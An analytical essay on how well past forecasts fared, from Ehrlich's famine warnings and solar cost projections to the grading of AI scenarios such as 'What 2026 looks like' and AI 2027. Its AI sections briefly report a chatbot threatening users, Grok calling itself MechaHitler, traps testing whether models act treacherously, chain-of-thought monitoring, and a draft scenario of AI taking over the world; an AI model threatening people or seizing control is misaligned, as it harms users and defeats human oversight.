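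Treating 2040 as a deadline would be a mistake. Suppose that throughout the pause, the yearly rate is 10% for solving alignment and 5% for the deal collapsing. After ten years, there is a 52% chance that researchers have solved alignment, a 26% chance that the deal collapsed first, and a 22% chance that neither has happened. If neither has happened and the countries end the pause, they give up the remaining chance of a solution. If they wait until one or the other happens, the overall chance of a solution before a collapse rises to 67%. The rates are invented, and a deal might well become more fragile with age, but the date alone is no reason to stop waiting while the deal is holding and a solution remains possible.

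## The record of forecasts outside AI

People made forecasts that depended on future inventions long before anyone worried about AI, and the deadlines for many of those forecasts have passed. If Deutsch is right that forecasters lean towards pessimism because they can't foresee solutions, those who left out new inventions should have been too pessimistic. Some were, but often for other reasons.

### Famine and the new wheat

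In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people in that decade, far fewer than he expected. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote the book.

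The book also contained three scenarios, which Ehrlich presented as possibilities, not predictions. Even in the most cheerful one, about half a billion people starve. He challenged readers to write a more hopeful story and said he wouldn't accept one in which spaceships arrive with food.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, developed wheat with short, stiff stems that could carry the heavier grain produced by more fertiliser without falling over. India bought 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest had never been much above 12 million tonnes before then, and in 1971 it was about 24 million.

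Borlaug's wheat existed several years before Ehrlich's book, and Indian farmers were already planting it, though people often tell this as a story about an invention that nobody foresaw. Ehrlich misjudged how quickly farmers would adopt the new seed and how much they would grow with it. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), instead attributes the error to projecting the growth of the population and its needs without allowing for people changing their behaviour when something becomes scarce. EUISS adds that war causes famines more often than overpopulation does, so even a perfect forecast of the food supply might not have predicted deaths well.

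### The price of solar power

Solar power is a better test, because several research teams forecast the same price. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams that build large models of the economy and the climate, which governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection and less than 46% in the most optimistic one.

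The nine teams' models share many assumptions, so this is closer to one mistake repeated many times than to 2,905 separate ones. Way and colleagues trace much of it to limits the modellers built in. Many models had a floor price, below which solar power could never fall, and a cap on how quickly countries could install it. The modellers added these limits because the models calculate the cheapest path, often with future prices known in advance, and might otherwise switch the world to solar power faster than anyone could build the panels. But real prices have repeatedly fallen below the floors, and every one of these limits made the projections more pessimistic about solar power.

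The cost of solar power had been falling since its first commercial use in 1958, but the modellers assumed that the improvement would slow down or stop. This isn't quite the mistake Deutsch describes, because nobody had to imagine a new source of energy.

A much simpler method did better. Wright's law says that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles:

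cost = *a* × (total production so far)^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* come from past data. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If production grows by 44% a year, which is solar power's average over thirty years, the total doubles about every 1.9 years and the cost falls by about 11% a year. According to Way and colleagues, a forecast published in 2010 that used this law was far more accurate about 2020 than any of the large models. Researchers have also tested a version that gives a range of error. They made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, using only the data available at each starting date, and the errors were about as large as the method had said they would be, up to 20 years ahead.

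But Wright's law only helps with technologies that are getting cheaper, and most aren't. Adjusted for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. Carbon capture is no cheaper after fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. By 2010, decades of falling costs had shown that solar power was one of the exceptions. A technology that nobody has built yet has no cost record, so a forecaster has to guess whether it will get cheaper.

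### Adding technology to a model of the world

The closest thing to an experiment on how leaving out inventions affects a forecast began with Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *World Dynamics* (1971), he described a computer model of the world from 1900 to 2100 that tracked population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution. In its standard run, growth ends in the twenty-first century as resources run down, and population and living standards decline.

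Cultural Evolution Society's *World Dynamics*, a teaching text that reproduces the model, notes that the model has no technological progress. Each year's resource use is calculated by multiplying the population by a normal amount per person and by a factor that depends on people's material standard of living. Pollution is calculated in a similar way. People in the model can get richer, but they never learn to maintain the same standard of living with fewer resources or less pollution.

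In a short note in *Science* in 1972, Robert Boyd added technology to the model as another quantity that could build up over time. Technology raised food production and reduced the resources used and pollution produced at a given standard of living. When he set the strength of these effects to match what technological optimists believed, the collapse no longer occurred in the model.

The result could change so much because growth and efficiency both compound. Suppose the world has enough of some resource to last 250 years at the present rate of use, but use grows by 2% a year. The resource will run out in about 90 years. If efficiency also improves by 1% a year, it will last about 125 years, and at 2% it will last the full 250. At 3%, annual use falls by 1% a year, and people will never use more than 100 years' worth at the present rate. A forecaster who is unsure whether efficiency will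 improve by 1% or 3% a year can't say whether the resource will ever run out.

Boyd's result showed that Forrester's model couldn't settle the argument, because the answer depended mostly on an assumption about invention. Forrester had put his own beliefs into the model and got his own conclusion. Boyd did much the same with the optimists' beliefs, so his result didn't show that the optimists were right.

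Forrester's colleagues at MIT had already tried adding some technology. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their team built a more detailed version of his model and used it for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). They tried runs with practically unlimited resources, then with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter, then with higher crop yields and better birth control as well. Each change removed one limit, and growth continued until it reached another. All these runs still ended in collapse before 2100. Forrester's simpler model can behave in the same way. In an example from the Cultural Evolution Society's text, halving the normal birth rate greatly improves the quality of life, but pollution also soars and eventually causes a collapse.

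*The Limits to Growth* assumed that most improvements would happen only once. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex reran the model with improvements that continued every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. For example, if pollution grows by 2% a year, a one-time cut to a quarter of its level is undone in about 70 years. But if people learn to produce 2% less pollution each year for the same output, pollution stops growing.

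The Sussex group published its critique as *Thinking about the Future*. *Models of Doom*, the reprint for readers abroad, included a sharp reply from the MIT team, who objected that real technology costs money, takes time to spread and has side effects. In a 2004 update, they let technologies for resources, pollution and farming improve by up to 4% a year once people saw a need for them, but with a long delay and a cost in capital. With all of these combined, the model mostly avoided a collapse, though living standards began to slip late in the century. This seems a better way to model invention than either side's first attempt, because it allows for more than one technology and includes the cost of progress.

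MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, criticises the Sussex group much more harshly. He argues that they faulted the MIT team for imprecise data and then relied on a mathematical faith in progress for which they had no precise data either. His charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but the MIT team also had to choose rates of improvement, and they had no better support for setting most of them to zero.

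The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, was that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if current trends continued unchanged, so it is too early to call it a failed prophecy, as many people do. The team also warned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year. There are better reasons to doubt the model itself. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, a column in *American Scientist*, examines the model's 150 equations closely and reports no more confidence in its predictive power as a result.

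### Inventions that didn't come on time

Forecasters can also count on an invention that doesn't arrive. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People have quoted this ever since as a promise of a vaccine by 1986, although she mentioned only testing. The first American trial of a candidate began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. But more than forty years after her announcement, no AIDS vaccine works well enough for doctors to use.

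Other inventions prevented many of the infections and deaths that people had hoped a vaccine would prevent. Drug combinations that control HIV came into use in 1996, and the number of Americans dying of AIDS fell by almost half the next year. In a trial that reported in 2024, more than 2,000 young women in South Africa and Uganda received an injection of the drug lenacapavir every six months, and none of them caught the virus. Someone who forecast a vaccine in 1984 would have been wrong, but a broader forecast that medicine would find some way to prevent most of the deaths would have been right, at least for patients who could get the drugs, which took twelve years to arrive while millions of people died.

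Fusion power has been late for even longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. No power station sells electricity from fusion yet. An American laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel in December 2022, about 3.2 megajoules from 2.1, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid.

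Supporters of fusion can point to a more careful forecast. In 1976 the American government drew up a plan in which the date of a demonstration plant depended on how much money Congress provided. An all-out effort would deliver one by 1990 and a moderate effort by 2005, while funding at about the existing level might never produce one. Later budgets mostly fell below that lowest level. The plan was therefore never really wrong, but nobody can tell whether the more expensive versions would have worked.

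Both forecasts were too optimistic, whereas the solar projections were too pessimistic. People who expect one promising invention soon tend to be too optimistic, because research can get stuck on a particular problem. People who assume that a whole field will stop improving tend to be too pessimistic, because there are many ways to improve it. A single forecast can easily contain both mistakes.

### A hundred expected innovations

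A few well-known examples can't show which mistake is more common. It helps to have a long list of predictions written down in advance, such as the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the innovations received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as a success. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles and nuclear explosives for mining. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list himself and found that 49% had clearly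 happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so a more generous grader could get a much better score.

It is harder to say how many successes Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) considers whether they meant something weaker than a 90–95% success rate. But their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of about 17% to 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than this, each must have had a chance of over 83%, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected more than 83 successes, but they got about 45.

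The two men expected far more from their list than it delivered, which doesn't look like a bias against invention. They weren't unusual. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions Americans made over fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. If forecasters usually went wrong by leaving out inventions, predictions that things would stay the same should have done worse than predictions of change, but Wise found no significant difference. He also found that people predicted the effects of a technology less accurately than the technology itself, and that experts did little better than anyone else.

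However, Albright's experts could grade only what was on the list, so its 45 successes don't show how many important inventions arrived that Kahn and Wiener hadn't listed. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a post about studies of this kind, was more troubled by failures to predict something at all, such as the web, than by predictions that came only partly true. A forecaster could be wrong about most of the inventions they name and still expect too little invention overall.

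The economist John Kay doubts that this happened with Kahn and Wiener. He argues that anyone in 1966 who had extended the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have expected far more than came, and would have underestimated only electronics. Kay did not count forecasts, but his judgement fits Albright's results by field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health, materials and defence. Wise's results varied just as widely across his 18 areas, from 18% correct for housing to 78% in the best area, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

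Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends in 1967 towards better performance and lower cost, which forecasters could extend. Solar power had the same advantage in 2010. But by 1967 aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years, and that trend was about to stop. In October 1967 an American test pilot flew an X-15 rocket plane at more than 7,200 kilometres an hour, which is still the speed record for a crewed, powered aircraft. Albright's rule might have given some warning of this, since it requires falling costs as well as rising performance, and extreme speed was not getting cheaper. Even so, it is easier now than it was in 1967 to see which trends were reliable.

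A score of 45% is also hard to judge without a comparison. Muehlhauser complains that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky discusses a rough comparison, the predictions that three famous science fiction writers made, often for fifty years or more ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, and Robert Heinlein got closer to 35%. The writers and the Hudson Institute predicted different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they give little sign that the institute's research made its forecasts much more accurate than the writers'.

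### The bet over metals

The best-known test of Ehrlich's views was a bet offered in 1980 by the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources less scarce. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and agreed on $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. That total fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

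Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and 59.5% of the 84 possible bets lasting 25 years. The decade Simon happened to choose was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich, although many people thought Simon's win had settled the argument in favour of invention.

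This result is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it sounds, because bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years. The 99 bets therefore contain only about as much information as ten separate ones. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten separate decades, which found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* attributes Ehrlich's majority largely to the collapse in prices after the First World War. Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* describes another rerun, in which Simon wins all but two of the bets that start between 1980 and 1993, and Ehrlich wins the later ones because of the boom in metal prices in the 2000s.

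Metal prices also depend on wars, recessions, cartels and speculation. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that a price shows how scarce a resource is relative to other resources, not how much of it is left. One ten-year bet should therefore change people's minds very little. If Simon had a 60% chance of winning under his own theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, someone who began undecided should have ended up 60% confident in Simon's theory.

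Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet in 1995 on a range of environmental and social trends. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of how well people lived. *Care to Wager Again?*, a two-part study of the offer, found that the trends researchers could measure mostly moved as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted over the next ten years. Simon could still have been right that people would live better, even though Ehrlich was right that the environment would get worse.

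### Remembered failures, prevented disasters and survivors

Simon's victory also shows how selectively people remember forecasts. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), a friend of Ehrlich's complains that virtually every article and obituary about him discusses the bet, but almost none gives its full background. Hardly anyone remembers a similar bet that a pessimist won in the same year, which Donella Meadows wrote about at the time. The climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures, and won within six months. His opponent, a global warming sceptic, said Hansen had "lucked out".

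This kind of memory can badly distort the record. Suppose that half of all forecasts of disaster come true, and that people retell 40% of the false alarms but only 10% of the correct warnings. Then 80% of the forecasts people hear about will be false alarms.

Stories about people who underestimated an invention can also be weak evidence of bad forecasting. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%, and he produced the first one three years later. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting*, a LessWrong post about such stories, points out that Fermi may still have been well calibrated. Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years is even weaker evidence, because he made it once, in private, at a discouraging moment in many years of work.

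Grading a complete list, as Albright and Wise did, largely avoids this problem, but there aren't many such lists. Muehlhauser looked for studies of large collections of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He found only a few, and concluded that all of them, including Albright's, had many of the same weaknesses. He had noticed vague wording, among other problems, in Kahn and Wiener's list.

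Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. EUISS gives the example of the fear that computers would crash on 1 January 2000, which led technicians to fix them in time. Similarly, a 1987 treaty restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and pollution controls reduced acid rain. A study that only checks whether the predicted disaster happened would count all of these warnings as mistakes. But this doesn't excuse every false alarm. Some countries, including Italy, did far less than the United States to prepare their computers for 2000 and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the danger was exaggerated.

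The Cultural Evolution Society's text makes a similar excuse for Ehrlich, saying that some of his predictions failed because the threat of population growth led to intensive research on farming and industry. His book can't have prompted the wheat research in Mexico, which the Rockefeller Foundation had already started in 1943, though earlier warnings about hunger may have helped prompt it. Either way, someone who forecasts a disaster should expect that other people have also noticed the problem and are already working on it.

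Nobody would be left to look back on a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast so far has been wrong, however dangerous the past was. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that humanity had a 1% or a 50% chance of destroying itself in the twentieth century. Survival is more likely if the danger was low, so by ordinary reasoning the probability that it was low should rise from 50% to 66%. Some philosophers object that survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else, and would leave the probability at 50%. Neither figure justifies much confidence that the danger was low.

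Historians can count famines, epidemics and wars, and check who predicted them, because these disasters leave most people alive. But people who live through a famine can prepare better for the next one, and nobody could do that after extinction. A good record of overcoming ordinary disasters therefore gives only limited reassurance that people would avoid extinction.

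## The record of AI scenarios

AI scenarios have a much shorter record than forecasts of wheat or solar power, because hardly anyone wrote a detailed one before 2021. The oldest scenario that people can check against events almost to its end is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In Kokotajlo's story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and by 2023 the excitement is excessive. The United States and China fight over computer chips in 2024. By 2025 companies focus less on making models bigger than on running them longer before they answer. They arrange the models in what he called bureaucracies, in which models write notes to themselves and pass work to one another. In 2026 these bureaucracies finally become useful assistants, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots.

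A lot of this happened. Researchers now call the notes chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) and the longer running inference scaling. Programmers build agents much like his bureaucracies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed some exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in the story, and the story's wave of AI propaganda never came.

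*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. It identifies 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last. The predictions averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.82 for Asimov's, which looked an average of 36 years ahead.

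The grader spent about an hour on this, went mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Other people have graded the same predictions differently. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier (2026) counts it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in which she and Kokotajlo go through the story year by year. Both graders agree that he was wrong to expect new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. Most of the factories opened late, and the shortage got worse.

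### Inventions the story named, absorbed and missed

Kokotajlo named several of the inventions that mattered most, including chain of thought and agents. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he was rather lucky to get the exact years. Popper's argument allows this kind of forecast, since these inventions followed from ideas people already had. Kokotajlo was even a little too cautious about them. His scenario for 2024 has models that write notes to themselves but keep getting distracted and end up writing gibberish, but that year OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way at length.

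He relied on a trend to account for other inventions, so he didn't have to say much about what they would be. He borrowed Cotra's estimates of how quickly AI would get cheaper, sped them up by about half, and concluded that by 2025 better methods would have cut the computing power needed to train a giant model to a tenth of what it was in 2020. If the requirement halved every 8 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it fell about 180-fold over those five years, and the trend allowed for far too little improvement from inventions he couldn't name.

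Kokotajlo did not predict how companies would train agents. In the story, companies train language models on games, starting with the board game Diplomacy, which AI learns to play as well as human experts in 2025. Companies actually trained agents on maths, coding and web research problems. He calls this part "totally wrong". He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because a model has to process a huge amount of visual information to play most video games, and few customers would pay much extra for it.

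He used games as a stand-in for an invention not yet made, and they turned out to be the wrong one. Useful agents still arrived about when he expected, because something else served the same purpose. This is the best evidence so far that a forecaster can name the wrong invention and still get the timing about right, at least when many companies are looking for anything that works.

None of the inventions he missed made AI progress slower than in his story. Where reality differed, it was often ahead. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, although Kokotajlo points out that its opponents hadn't been told they were playing a machine. In the story, self-driving cars still weren't expected soon in 2023, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

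The safety research in the story is less impressive, probably on purpose. Researchers start a big project to have AI work out what goes on inside other AIs, and set traps to see whether models will act treacherously. The traps give confusing results that people argue about, as happened in much of 2025. Nobody in the story uses the models' notes to check on them, but reading a model's chain of thought has since become one of the main ways to do this. That was a modest but helpful surprise, a by-product of an invention meant to make models more capable.

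### The propaganda that didn't come

The story is gloomiest about politics. Political campaigns, governments and technology companies use AI to learn which messages persuade people. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and people call it a miracle that the United States isn't in a civil war.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed" the change in technology companies' politics. He had noticed in 2021 that many of them openly leaned left and applied their moderation rules accordingly, and he expected them to do the same with AI. Instead, openly leaning left went out of fashion, and some companies switched sides. Elon Musk bought Twitter, which became less of an echo chamber than Kokotajlo would have predicted.

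He still thinks the methods he described are technically possible, so his mistake was about what people would choose to do with AI. No unforeseen invention protected the public. Collier suggests it may have helped that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, give rather similar answers to many political questions. They apparently do so because they learn from much the same text, and developers have found the similarity hard to change.

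Kokotajlo isn't sure how wrong he was. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and a company that wanted to influence its users would do it too subtly for outsiders to notice. He says the effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted.

If he did overestimate it, he got the technology roughly right but predicted consequences that were too dark. He underestimated some of AI's other effects on society. He wrote that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026, and he now thinks it has had more effect than that. He also says that billions of people use chatbots, not the hundreds of millions in the story.

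In a later comment on the story, Kokotajlo explained that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that his median for transformative AI was then around 2029. He stopped partly because he found the takeover difficult to write. Many readers who expected transformative AI to take another twenty years or more thought his 2026 sounded about right, but he believed they hadn't noticed how close it was to disaster. Graders have therefore only been able to score the part of the forecast before the takeover.

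### AI 2027 at about three quarters speed

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, and its own team has graded them. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI progressed in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. Some of the results were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
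| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leading company and its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team gave each of its quantitative predictions a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the best score on the coding test rose 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The actual rise was 2.5 points, so on the simplest calculation the multiplier would be about 0.2. The valuation took about six months from publication instead of two, so its multiplier would be about a third.

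The plain average of the fifteen multipliers is 75% and their median is 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done well, so the team averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. This choice is reasonable, since computing power matters mainly for what it lets AI do, but it changes the result as much as a year of evidence might.

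One prediction has two grades, depending on whether progress is compared with the team's 2025 model or with its published graph, which contained an error. On the version of METR's task-length test that requires 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph.

By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate to 70–90%. The later grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, isn't quite comparable to the first, because the team removed some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. The coding test prediction was one of the worst misses in the first grading, so removing it would by itself raise the average.

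Kokotajlo uses the grade to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. He expects one in mid-2027 if AI continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 if it continues at 60%. This assumes that the scenario has the order of events right and only the timing wrong. That assumption was reasonable for 2025 and 2026, when the scenario mostly extended trends, but it is much less safe for 2027, when the scenario's speed depends on inventions.

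The hardest number to grade is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, the speedup reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The team hadn't seen that result when it wrote the scenario, and it has since lowered its estimate for early 2025. A team member wrote in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that the lower estimate arguably makes the grade too harsh, because AI did become much more useful during the year, though from a lower starting point.

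Estimates for 2026 still vary enormously. A later METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 4 times on average in April 2026. Kokotajlo's guess is 2. He thinks that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20. The wait in months is then

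5 × log₂(19/1),

or about 21. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would make it 44 months. Starting from 4, with the doubling time of 3.5 months that Kokotajlo derives from Anthropic's surveys, would make it 9. Forecasters who disagree this much about the present can't learn much yet by comparing it with the scenario.

Kokotajlo was struck that three different ways of estimating the date gave almost the same answer, and that the grading of *AI 2027* roughly agreed with them. This agreement is a little less impressive because he chose the inputs to all three, and the team admits that it may have unintentionally leaned towards its existing views. His median estimate has also moved both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

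### The calls without numbers

The team thinks most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while coding agents took off. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that their models might help someone make a biological weapon, and tightened their safeguards. The team also predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users, but in July xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. The team calls this only a potential counterexample, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked and it thinks this case was partly provoked.

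The team is happy with its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but considers the next one, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes an enormous effort to get more chips. The team has seen no sign of this, though Chinese models seem to be about as far behind as it predicted. By this point in the story, OpenBrain is also secure against major criminal hackers. The team doesn't think the real companies are, partly because they can't yet protect themselves against AI agents.

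The scenario's largest error was to predict that far more people would name AI as an important issue. The share who do has hardly changed in the survey the team chose to track. The team suspects that it chose a bad measure, since people plainly talk about AI much more than they did. It may be right, but forecasters will rarely be wrong if they can change the measure afterwards.

In the last months of 2026 in the scenario, a much cheaper model comes out, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Nobody can fairly grade these predictions until 2026 is over.

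Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event had interrupted it. It has been too fast so far, but the team didn't attribute this to any such event when it graded the scenario. Progress on several measures was slower than expected. No unforeseen invention has derailed the scenario either, but there has been little opportunity for that, because the first inventions it requires aren't due until March 2027. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence about neuralese, and no evidence about the training method that saves everyone in the "slowdown" ending.

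Lifland did allow for what the team might have overlooked. In 2025 its model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, and he moved his own median to 2030 because of "unknown unknowns". He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the 2026 update, similarly lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Both adjustments account for unlisted obstacles, so both make the forecast later. An unlisted invention could just as well make AI arrive sooner, but people who build detailed models of progress seem to worry more about obstacles they have missed.

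### Forecasts with odds attached

*AI 2027* was too fast, but most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been too slow. The largest error in Cotra's 2020 report was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander says that Cotra predicted company spending and the price of computing power well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200% (quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold improvement.

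Her number came mainly from a study of how much less computation was needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition program from 2012. Alexander argues that this was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while those at the frontier still had many left to find. If so, she was right to use a trend to stand for unknown inventions, but she measured it on a task where few inventions were left to make. She had said she was least sure of this part of the report.

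In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

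Both groups had at least given odds, so their errors could be measured. Participants were much too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air and about cheap hydrogen, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The pattern is similar in Kahn and Wiener's list, where the forecasts about computers did best.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts on AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

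People who follow AI very closely do better, and their errors are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey from the start of 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in 2024 that AI would match human researchers by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its main predictions as on track, including the pace of AI capabilities, two as open, and two as too early to grade. It grades one as clearly wrong, the prediction that models anyone can download would fade. Much of the essay's argument about China depends on that prediction, because a country can't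 keep a lead for long if others can freely use models that are nearly as good. This was again a failure to predict how an invention would spread, which Wise also found harder than predicting the invention itself.

### What fast progress says about the ending

People who were right to expect fast progress may still be wrong about disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts were also less wrong about the maths Olympiad. But when the institute compared individual participants, it found no clear link between the accuracy of their short-term forecasts and how worried they were about extinction.

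Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will progress slowly, a 25% chance that it will progress quickly and turn out well, and a 25% chance that it will progress quickly and end in disaster. Suppose also that the progress of the past five years was four times as likely if AI is on a fast path as if it is on a slow one. The three probabilities then become 20%, 40% and 40%. Disaster is now more likely because slow progress is less likely. Good and bad endings to fast progress are still equally likely, because people who expected either one predicted the same progress over those five years.

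To choose between them, a forecaster needs events on which they disagree, and these are hard to score. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grading post noted that the team can check its benchmark predictions precisely, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should persuade her of *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that his 2021 story had to cover three or four changes in technology, from text predictors to chatbots, chain of thought and agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more such changes, ending with an intelligence explosion, so he expected it to be harder to get right.

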